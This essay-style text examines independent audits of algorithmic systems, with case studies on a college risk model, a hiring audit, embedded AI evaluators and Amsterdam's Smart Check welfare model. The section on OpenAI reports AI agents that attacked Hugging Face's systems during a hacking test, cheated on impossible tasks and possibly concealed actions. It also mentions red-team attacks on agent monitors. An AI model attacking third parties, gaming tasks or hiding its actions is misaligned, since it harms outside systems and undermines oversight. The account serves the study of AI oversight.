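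Researchers learned much more at Centennial College, also in Ontario, after a collaboration lasting several years. McConvey, Das and colleagues (2026) obtained the data and design specifications behind the college's early warning system, built a replica from them, and examined it stage by stage in *Fairness Audits of Institutional Risk Models in Deployed ML Pipelines*.

The data covered 102,353 students from 2011 to 2019. The system uses one model for domestic students and another for international students. Each model estimates a student's probability of success, and the system then labels the 50% of students with the highest probabilities low risk, the next 27% medium risk and the last 23% high risk.

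The design specifications revealed a problem that no test of the outputs would have shown. The system counts students as unsuccessful if they withdraw, fail or transfer, so someone who leaves for a better programme elsewhere counts the same as someone who fails every course. Advisers read a high-risk label as a sign that a student needs help, but it may only mean that the student is likely to transfer.

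With the outcomes, the researchers could also see which unsuccessful students the model missed. Among domestic students who did not succeed, it had wrongly predicted success for 32% of the women and 23% of the men. The difference by age was larger, with an error rate of 61% for those aged 36 to 40 and 20% for those aged 19 or 20. Older students did better on average, so the model tended to overlook the ones who were struggling.

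The tiers caused further problems. The medium tier covered students with a probability of success from about 41% to 80%, and the predictions were least reliable there. An auditor who saw only the labels would not know that the system treated such different students alike. About 21% of the students in the high-risk tier succeeded. Because each tier is a fixed share of students, the system would label 23% of them high risk even in a year when nearly everyone was doing well.

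McConvey and colleagues argue, on weaker evidence, that the tiers also widened the disparities between groups. Among unsuccessful students, 74% of the men and 63% of the women were in the high-risk tier. To show that the tiers increased this disparity, the researchers cite a gap between men and women that grew from 36% to 40%, but they do not explain how those figures relate to the first two. For international and domestic students, they compare a ratio of high-risk labels with a ratio of the models' accuracy, although the two ratios measure different things.

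This access was unusually rich but still had gaps. The researchers had no data on race or disability, and they audited a replica, which may differ from the system the college runs. If the college allowed it, they could check the replica by running the same students' data through both and comparing the scores. They also had no records of which students advisers had contacted or what help those students received. They would need the advisers' appointment records, which are not in the model or its training data, to find out whether the system's mistakes kept anyone from earning a degree.

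## Can an auditor be independent of the organisation that grants access?

The researchers who rebuilt Centennial College's early warning system could do so only because the college gave them its data and specifications. Most auditors who want to look inside a system depend on the auditee in the same way. Unless a law gives them access, they need the auditee's consent, and the auditee can set conditions on which questions they ask, who pays, how long they stay and what they publish. An auditor who rejects these conditions stays independent but has no more access than any other outsider.

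### A hiring company pays for its own audit

The start-up pymetrics screened job applicants by having them play short computer games. For each client, it trained a model on how the client's successful employees played and recommended applicants who played similarly. The company promised to check each model before the client used it against the US four-fifths rule, under which an impact ratio below 0.8 is suspect.

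Computer scientists at Northeastern University examined that promise in what they called a cooperative audit, described in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021). Their main question, agreed with the company, was whether its software carried out the four-fifths check correctly. They also asked whether the models used applicants' sex or race as an input, and whether a careless or dishonest employee could get around the check. They read the company's source code to answer these questions.

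pymetrics paid the university roughly $100,000. It paid in advance, so the fee did not depend on the result, and the auditors kept the right to publish what they found. They concluded that the check worked as the company had promised. Four of the paper's eight authors worked at pymetrics, including its chief executive. The university team did the auditing, but it is harder to be blunt about a company in a paper written with its staff.

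Critics objected that the question was too narrow. The auditors did not establish whether the games identify people who are good at the job, or whether they put disabled applicants at a disadvantage. The objection is strong, because a tool that chose applicants by lottery would also pass the four-fifths test in the long run. Wilson and colleagues defend their approach as making audits "practical, independent, and constructive", so that companies have a reason to take part. This defence is fair as long as the company tells its customers only that it passed a test of one calculation, not that its tool is fair.

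### Scope: seven questions at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a hacking test attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and one from the research organisation Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out their terms.

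The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigators were not to examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, although it says the agents continued to compromise its systems after that.

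A scope like this can bias a report even if every sentence in it is true. The investigators found that the test had contributed, because many of its tasks were impossible, which drove the agents to look for ways to cheat. Training may have contributed as much or more, but it was out of scope. Readers therefore learn about the cause for which the test's designers were partly responsible, and much less about the one for which OpenAI was responsible.

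The investigators also could not query the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and withdrawn it from its own researchers too. That makes it less likely that OpenAI was hiding something from METR in particular, but the investigators could still only read what the model had done. They could not change its instructions and see whether it would do it again.

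### Time: from two days to six

OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days. They worked from about 285 records of what individual agents had done and thought, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. This sample cannot show what share of the agents took part, because the search was less likely to find agents that stayed out of the attack.

METR noted the gaps in its draft reports, and OpenAI invited the team back twice, for six days in all. On the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 records, selected with a much simpler search for any agent that used the agents' main communication channel. To test whether the set was complete, the investigators drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimated from this sample that the agents in their records had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Any auditor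 who has to rely on records chosen by the auditee can run a check like this if there is a second source to compare them with.

The extra days also let the team correct a mistake. They had thought a word recurring in the messages referred to a phase of the agents' work, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

The records often ran to millions of words or word fragments each, far too many for people to read even in six days. The investigators therefore left much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. They had no specific evidence that it had misled them, but they could not rule it out. With more time, they could have checked more of its work by hand.

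### Payment: money and other debts

METR's policy is to take no payment from the companies it assesses, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. This is a smaller conflict of interest than a fee, because METR could apply the free use only to the investigation. But OpenAI still decided how much analysis METR could run and how fast.

An auditor who takes no money may still need the auditee's goodwill. In a footnote, METR explains that it depends on good relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It says these considerations affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, though it stands by its conclusions. This suggests that the prospect of future access can influence an auditor much as the prospect of another contract can.

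Personal ties can have a similar effect. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. In a young field where most experts know one another, a rule that strict might leave very few people eligible to do the work. A more realistic minimum would be to disclose the ties and keep the people who have them off the audit.

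Refusing payment also requires another source of income. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Commercial firms usually have to charge someone. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. In a pool, several companies pay into one fund, so no single auditee can punish an auditor by withholding a fee, though the auditor may still fear losing access.

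### Publication: what readers never see

OpenAI agreed from the start that METR could describe the scope and terms of the investigation. OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public, which covered almost all the evidence. METR had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in its private report to OpenAI. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased others.

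At the top of the report, METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. This is useful because readers at least know where evidence is missing. But METR also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and readers cannot see those changes. An auditor could publish the auditee's comments, or at least list the changes made in response. There would be less to disclose under Lam and colleagues' stricter limit on what an auditee may change.

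In a second assessment, from August to October 2026, METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic estimating how fast the company was improving its models. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, again without payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

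The missing evidence matters because the estimate depends on choices made in the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that alternative choices give a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. The low end would mean little had changed, while the high end would mean a year now brings almost three years of progress at the earlier rate. METR gives reasons for a figure around two, but outsiders cannot fully check them.

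In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused to give a British parliamentary committee the unredacted report, saying that the missing information could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. This would address White's objection fairly well, because a committee can read a document without publishing it. The report could still leak, but Anthropic already accepts that risk with METR.

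An auditor who has read the redacted text and is allowed to comment on it gives readers some protection against a company that redacts whatever is embarrassing. METR (2026) reviewed all five redactions in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6. It judged that disclosing each one would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It also pointed out that one passage labelled as intellectual property contained none, although it was commercially sensitive.

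### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have since promised outsiders more access than METR had in August. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and work in company offices. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

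In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The assessors publish independently, but the announcement lets OpenAI request delays. Each has its own task:

- Apollo Research is assessing whether models could covertly work against their developers. It has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
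- METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind to date, and to test how well the company monitors its models.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI to monitor and debug training.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators employee-level access. Transluce also says, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. That description seems apt because OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's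 findings, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

The table compares the published terms on what readers will get to see.

| Agreement | What the company can block | What it can redact | What the assessor can say about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and METR, August | Anything outside the seven questions was out of scope | Any non-public information, except the scope and terms | Where important redactions occurred, in agreed wording |
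| Anthropic and METR, October | It has no veto | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Whether each redaction was justified |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research, November | Statements by staff that it will not attest and Apollo cannot confirm independently | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions and refused attestations limit the conclusions |
| OpenAI and Transluce, November | Results on models used only inside the company | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Which access it refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

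The terms of METR's agreement with Anthropic protect publication best, because Anthropic gave up its veto and listed the grounds for redaction beforehand. Yet METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress, published three weeks after the agreement was announced, omitted most of its best evidence. When the subject of an assessment is a trade secret, even narrow grounds for redaction can cover most of the evidence.

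The most troubling restriction is on Transluce, which will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but may not publish any results about it. The main model in the July incident was also one that OpenAI did not intend to release. If Transluce found a serious fault in such a model, the public would not learn of it from the report, but OpenAI's board would, because its Safety and Security Committee receives an unredacted version. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee. These arrangements are a safeguard as long as the committee is willing to overrule the company's managers.

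OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who take part, and it may screen them for conflicts of interest and security. A company could use this power to keep out its sharpest critics. Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI turned down, and it would help to also publish how many proposed staff OpenAI rejected.

The assessors have gained some control over their questions. In August the team had to answer a fixed list. The new agreement lets METR set its own priorities, but only within one training run, according to OpenAI's terms as quoted by Mowshowitz. An auditor who can freely investigate a surprising result within that run is less likely to miss its cause, but will not find out whether other runs had the same problem.

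### Proposals for protecting the auditor

The terms vary so much because each assessor negotiates its own. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues published in January 2026, proposes common rules instead. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and anyone moving from an AI company to an audit firm, or the reverse, would have to wait before starting. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

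Auditors would choose their own measures and could widen an audit when something unexpected came up. They could publish a redacted report and give the full one to the board, the executives and, in some cases, a regulator. If such a rule had covered METR's work at Anthropic, a regulator might already have the report that the MPs are asking for.

The proposal also says that if a company withholds access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, which means treating the refusal as evidence against the company's claim. Suppose a company claims that its monitoring catches nearly all misbehaviour by its agents, but will not let the auditor see the alerts. The auditor would report that the claim had failed, or at least that it deserved little confidence, instead of leaving it out of the report. The company would therefore gain nothing by withholding a log that would have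 counted against it.

Somebody still has to decide what counts as a good reason to refuse access. OpenAI said it refused queries to the main model because it had shut the model off from everyone. That is a better reason than secrecy alone, but OpenAI made that decision itself. If shutting a model down always excused a company from letting auditors test it, companies would have a reason to shut models down quickly after an incident. A company could instead keep such a model in secure storage and give investigators supervised access.

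An adverse inference also puts little pressure on a company that can walk away from the audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes that governments require audits of companies that sell them AI, and that a non-profit "auditor of auditors" have the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Of all the proposals, these would probably shift the most power to auditors, because a company that refused an audit could lose sales to governments. Several of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work and bargaining power if governments adopted these proposals. That is no reason to reject them, but a regulator should also hear from people who would not benefit.

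Other proposals focus on assessors who work inside companies. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least quarterly and clear routes for raising concerns. By that standard, OpenAI's six-week and four-month pilots are only a start. A right to publish findings cannot guarantee that they will influence the company's decisions, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded work "may not amount to much" if they have little influence.

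### Do weak audits do more harm than good?

Gyges thinks that placing METR inside Anthropic is worse than useless as a check. Gyges argues that the team is too small and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has, so presenting it as oversight misleads the public. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners in large banks. An important difference is that a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot remove the examiners.

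Readers sometimes credit assessors with more power than they have. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* was written because people were unsure whether METR was an auditor. It states that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. If an organisation can gain a reputation as an auditor without meaning to, a company that advertises an "independent assessment" can easily encourage the same mistake.

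The case for limited audits is that the alternative may be no external audit at all. Goyal and colleagues note that the three researchers at OpenAI carried out the only external investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that the incident did not trigger California's reporting law, which is largely confined to deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks outside testing. Without OpenAI's consent, the public would have had to rely on the two companies' accounts. The investigators published findings that reflected badly on OpenAI, including that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

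Short, restricted exercises have also found faults that companies could repair. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents, and that one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. Limiting an audit's scope weakens a finding that a fault exists much less than a finding that there are none.

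An invented example shows when each side is right. Suppose 30 of 100 companies have a serious fault. Thorough audits would catch 27 of them, limited audits would catch only 6, and neither would raise false alarms.

| | Faults found | Companies with a clean report | Share of those with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0 | None | – |
| Limited audits | 6 | 94 | 26% |
| Thorough audits | 27 | 73 | 4% |

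A clean report from a limited audit should hardly reassure anyone, since it lowers the estimated chance of a fault only from 30% to 26%. A customer who mistakes the audit for a thorough one will believe the chance is 4%.

The limited audits can do harm if their clean reports lead customers to stop doing their own checks. Suppose those checks would have found 10 of the 30 faults. If customers stop, only the 6 faults that the auditors caught will be found, and the public will be worse off than with no audits. If customers keep checking, the audits can only add to what they find. Clean reports can do harm in the same way if they lead a government to decide that it no longer needs a law.

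So the critics are right to object to limited audits that companies present as full ones, but not to limited audits whose readers know the limits. METR gave its readers a good chance of knowing them by listing the excluded questions, the missing data and the unreliable AI analysis in the same report as its findings. Two earlier rounds of such criticism had helped persuade OpenAI to hand over more data.

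## Do an audit's findings last once the report is delivered?

An organisation may ignore the recommendations of a correct audit, in which case nothing changes unless someone puts pressure on the organisation. Even if it acts on every recommendation, the system, its users or its data may later change until the findings no longer describe the system, and new measurements are needed.

### Which audits led to changes

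In *AI auditing* (2024), Birhane, Steed and colleagues looked for the consequences of past audits. They collected 341 academic studies published from 2018 to 2022 and compared them with the work of journalists, civil society groups, government bodies, law firms and consultancies. For each group, they recorded why the auditors started, what they examined and how, and any documented change that followed, such as a fine or a withdrawn product.

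Only some of the audits had visible consequences. Academics usually measured a problem and rarely demanded that anyone fix it. In studies of particular products, models or algorithms, 32.5% of the abstracts mentioned bias and only 14% mentioned accountability. Journalists had the most impact. Their work helped to end the use of an algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients when allocating liver transplants. Civil society groups also got results, often by going to court.

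Audits that companies paid for produced fewer visible results. HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and set its scope. The company later announced that it would stop analysing candidates' faces, but only after a privacy group had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission.

The ranking of the groups is weak evidence because Birhane and colleagues chose two of the most prominent news outlets for their journalism sample but gathered the academic studies by systematic search. Consultancies also keep much of their work confidential, so a company may have fixed a fault without anyone outside knowing.

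Birhane and colleagues report that audits had more effect when the auditors named a specific target, stated what it should change and took the results to people who could apply pressure. Timing and the type of auditor mattered less. They count anyone under contract to the audited organisation as an internal auditor, which would include many pilot auditors. Internal auditors get access early but can struggle to persuade managers to act.

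A pilot auditor usually cannot take findings to the press, but can write recommendations that someone could later check. Each one names the person responsible, a deadline and the evidence that would show the problem was fixed. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) draws a related lesson from Birhane and colleagues, that auditors should state at the start why they are assessing a system and what they want to achieve.

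### What happens to accepted recommendations

Organisations often accept an audit's recommendations, as the companies audited by the British data protection regulator did, but this does not guarantee that they will act on them. Amsterdam's promises were unusually easy to check. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), the city's executive accepted all five of the local court of audit's recommendations on managing algorithms. It promised to work out a system of periodic evaluations in the first half of 2024, to clarify who should test for bias and when, and to be more open.

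Outsiders have had trouble checking this kind of openness. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, asked the ten largest Dutch municipalities, including Amsterdam, for the impact assessments of their algorithms. Eight missed the legal deadline for deciding on the request, and the group concluded that municipalities still provide too little information about how they use algorithms.

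A second audit is better evidence that findings have lasted than an organisation's promise to act on them. Rotterdam's court of audit published a highly critical report on the city's algorithms in 2021 and later examined them again at the council's request. According to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*, the court's criticism was considerably milder the second time. This suggests the city had improved, although the court may also have chosen different algorithms or questions.

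### Smart Check: a model that passed its tests

Amsterdam also has a well-documented case of findings that did not last. When someone there applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a machine learning model to take over the caseworker's first screening. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city wanted to keep people from receiving too much and then having to pay it back.

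The city used a type of model that lets people see how it calculates a score. The model scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged any that scored above 0.56. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid characteristics that could stand in for them, such as postcodes.

They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, as Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports. The city then ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

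| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by that measure, since they were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but it was unfair to Dutch applicants by the third. No adjustment could have equalised all the measures while the groups differed in how often their applications needed investigating.

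The original model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city tested its caseworkers in the same way, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than other people.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. For non-Western applicants, they gave less weight to cases that had deserved investigation and more weight to cases that had not. They did the reverse for Western applicants. In tests on past applications, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared. The developers did not try to correct other gaps, and the one between parents and people without children grew.

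By the spring of 2023 the city had done nearly everything an auditor could ask for. It had assessed the effects on privacy and human rights and used the Netherlands Court of Audit's framework. Its data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved the project. The main opposition came from the Participation Council, a committee that includes welfare recipients. In March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment, arguing that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

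### What the live trial showed

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model. Lighthouse Reports says the trial lasted from June to August, while the city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The city had wanted fewer investigations and a higher success rate, but investigations increased, and the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

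The extra investigations probably happened because a threshold that suited the training data was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city could have raised the threshold. Lighthouse Reports found no equally simple explanation for why the bias reversed.

Some of the reversal may have been chance. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be about 18%, a gap of just over 3 percentage points. The margin of error on that gap would be almost 4 points with groups of this size. On these assumptions, a few months of data might not be enough to tell whether a model is biased. Even if the reversal was chance, that would not have justified using Smart Check, which also had to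 find errors better than caseworkers did.

It is unclear how directly the city could compare the model with the old process. Pulitzer Center describes a caseworker reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old process, which made a direct comparison of bias impossible. Any organisation planning a trial should keep the old process running on at least a random share of cases.

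### Why the city stopped

Rutger Groot Wassink, who ran social affairs for the city, told the council in late November 2023 that he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to defend a model with so much bias. The project team had wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. The city estimates it spent €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The city acted on the finding about the model but has been slower to act on the one about its caseworkers. It returned screening to them, although its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times. A city can stop using a model more easily than it can close a department, and an auditor who tests both should write recommendations for both.

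The city let outsiders check much of this. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law kept the city from sharing applicants' records, so journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals. The journalists had to trust those totals. The city also could not fully reproduce its earlier results, partly because it could not recreate the original split between training and test data. If it had stored that split, a later auditor could have repeated the tests exactly.

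### Continuous auditing

An auditor's approval of Smart Check in spring 2023 would have been out of date by autumn. In continuous auditing, the auditor keeps assessing a system's risks and safeguards while people use it. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, distinguish this from continuous monitoring, in which managers check their own operations. Both can use the same records.

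The parties first agree on what will start a new audit, which can be a fixed date, a new setting or complaints. Benbouzid and colleagues include complaints from people the system affects but who do not use it. Those people may not know that a model scored them, so complaints are an unreliable trigger. Smart Check suggests adding changes that the organisation can detect itself: a retrained model, a new threshold, or a sudden rise in the share of people flagged.

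**Logs.** The organisation then has to record what the auditor will need. For a tool like Smart Check, that would include:

- the version of the model and the threshold in force when it scored each application
- the application's data, its score and whether the model flagged it
- what the caseworker decided and what any investigation found
- the results of checking a random sample of applications that the model did not flag, since otherwise nobody learns what it missed
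- applicants' sex, nationality and other characteristics for measuring bias, stored separately with restricted access

Few teams seem to keep such records. Foalem and colleagues studied 85 open-source machine learning projects that used software libraries for fairness, privacy, security or explaining a model's output. They sampled 340 lines of code that write to a log and sorted them by what each one recorded.

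| What the line recorded | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No metric, mostly general messages for finding bugs | 249 | 73.2% |
| Training settings | 48 | 14.1% |
| Model performance, such as accuracy | 17 | 5.0% |
| The model's learned weights | 15 | 4.4% |
| Unclear | 11 | 3.2% |

None of the categories covers fairness or privacy. The developers of these projects had already taken an interest in these issues, so other developers may record even less. But companies may keep better logs in private systems, and some of the projects may never have been used to make decisions about real people.

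Foalem and colleagues propose that teams also log measures of fairness, of privacy protection and of how much each input influenced a result. They sent a survey to 2,735 contributors to the projects, but only 22 replied, so it is weak evidence about developers in general. One of the 22 blamed a lack of commitment from leadership. The proposed list consists mainly of calculated measures, but an auditor also needs the individual cases, because a fairness score calculated for men and women cannot show how the system treats parents.

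Finally, the organisation calculates a chosen measure at regular intervals and raises an alarm if the result crosses a limit. Benbouzid and colleagues give the example of testing gender fairness on the latest batch of outputs and recording any result below 95%. They do not explain how large a batch should be or why the limit is 95%, though both choices matter a great deal.

In an invented example, a city receives 1,000 welfare applications a month, half of them from women. It uses Amsterdam's measure, the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flags. The alarm goes off if the gap between women and men exceeds 3.5 percentage points in one month or 2.1 points over three months. If the model treated both groups equally, chance alone would push the gap past each limit about one time in 20.

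| Month | Women wrongly flagged | Men wrongly flagged | Gap this month | Gap over three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 of 500 | 41 of 500 | −0.2 points | – |
| 2 | 50 of 500 | 38 of 500 | 2.4 points | – |
| 3 | 52 of 500 | 39 of 500 | 2.6 points | 1.6 points |
| 4 | 51 of 500 | 40 of 500 | 2.2 points | 2.4 points: alarm |

No single month set off the alarm, because 500 people per group were too few to distinguish a gap of this size from chance. Over months 2 to 4, the model wrongly flagged 153 women and 117 men, and the combined gap was over the limit. Larger batches can reveal smaller gaps, but the city has to wait longer for them, and people are harmed in the meantime. By the time of the alarm, 35 more women than men had faced a needless investigation.

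Checking more groups also produces more false alarms. Lighthouse Reports compared applicants in eight ways, including by sex, age and citizenship. If each comparison had an independent one-in-20 chance of a false alarm, about a third of batches would produce at least one. The city should therefore decide beforehand which alarms stop the system at once and which lead to a closer look.

An alarm shows that the results have changed, but somebody still has to find out why, and should check whether the mix of cases has changed. openresearch.amsterdam's *Analyzing Bias in Machine Learning* describes a model whose measured bias fell from 0.40 to 0.16 after the developers mixed old and new cases before dividing them into training and test data.

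### What it costs, and who should do it

The calculations take little effort, but finding out whether the model was right takes staff time. If the invented city checked 50 unflagged applications a month at two hours each, it would spend 1,200 hours a year, more than half the hours AstraZeneca's whole audit took. These checks should rely on documents the city already has, to avoid creating the needless investigations the tool was meant to prevent.

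Benbouzid and colleagues suggest saving effort by documenting only failed tests, error rates and a few chosen measures. This makes sense for what the auditor reads, but the organisation should keep the underlying cases for as long as privacy law allows. New questions are hard to answer without them, as happened with the calibration tool, whose log was missing.

Continuous auditing also brings the auditor closer to the developers, especially if they work together throughout a project. An auditor who suggested the method for correcting a model's bias may find it hard to report a year later that the method failed. Lam and colleagues have a similar worry about auditors who run their own tests. The auditor may also come to share the team's hopes. Smart Check's team knew that the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct the bias, and after the live trial some of them still wanted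 to continue.

In Amsterdam, an elected politician could overrule the team, so the decision did not depend on the team. Other organisations could divide the work similarly. The developers would calculate the measures, someone outside the team would set the limits and decide whether to stop the system, and an auditor who had not advised on the design would recalculate some of the results from the raw logs. This costs more than leaving everything to one embedded auditor, so it is easiest to justify for systems that can do serious harm.

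### A shared register of failures

Other cities could avoid repeating Amsterdam's mistakes if they knew about them. Benbouzid and colleagues propose that organisations keep registers of past failures, as aviation does, and preferably share them. Public collections of AI incidents already exist, but the researchers consider one of them, the AIAAIC repository, too thin to use in an audit. An auditor needs to know which safeguards failed and under what conditions. The table lists the items they want recorded for each incident, with the entries for Smart Check.

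| Item | Entry for Smart Check |
|---|---|
| Safeguards that failed | Leaving out sensitive characteristics; reweighting the training cases |
| Safeguards that worked | Measuring bias in a live trial; an official with the power to stop it |
| Related research | Work on reweighting and on conflicts between fairness measures |
| Actual impact, and on whom | Nearly 1,600 applicants scored; women and Dutch nationals wrongly flagged more often |
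| Estimated cost | About €535,000 |
| Similar cases | Rotterdam's welfare fraud model, which that city suspended |
| Conditions in which it happened | Over half of training cases deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged about 7% of people |

Benbouzid and colleagues would use their lifecycle model as a template for a register of past failures, so that an auditor could look up the failures recorded for each step under examination. A single organisation could start such a register. Sharing the register is harder, since a company that describes its failures may help its competitors or invite lawsuits.

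The Dutch government's Algorithm Register, by contrast, is meant to tell the public which algorithms the authorities use. It has grown to include over 1,300 algorithms from more than 500 organisations, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026). Amsterdam, which helped pioneer the register, promised in 2023 to improve the quality of its own entries.

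The city last changed its Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check in September 2025, almost two years after cancelling the project. The entry lists the model as out of use but omits the results of the live trial and the reason for stopping. It still describes the model as better than staff at choosing applications to investigate, and as fairer than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.
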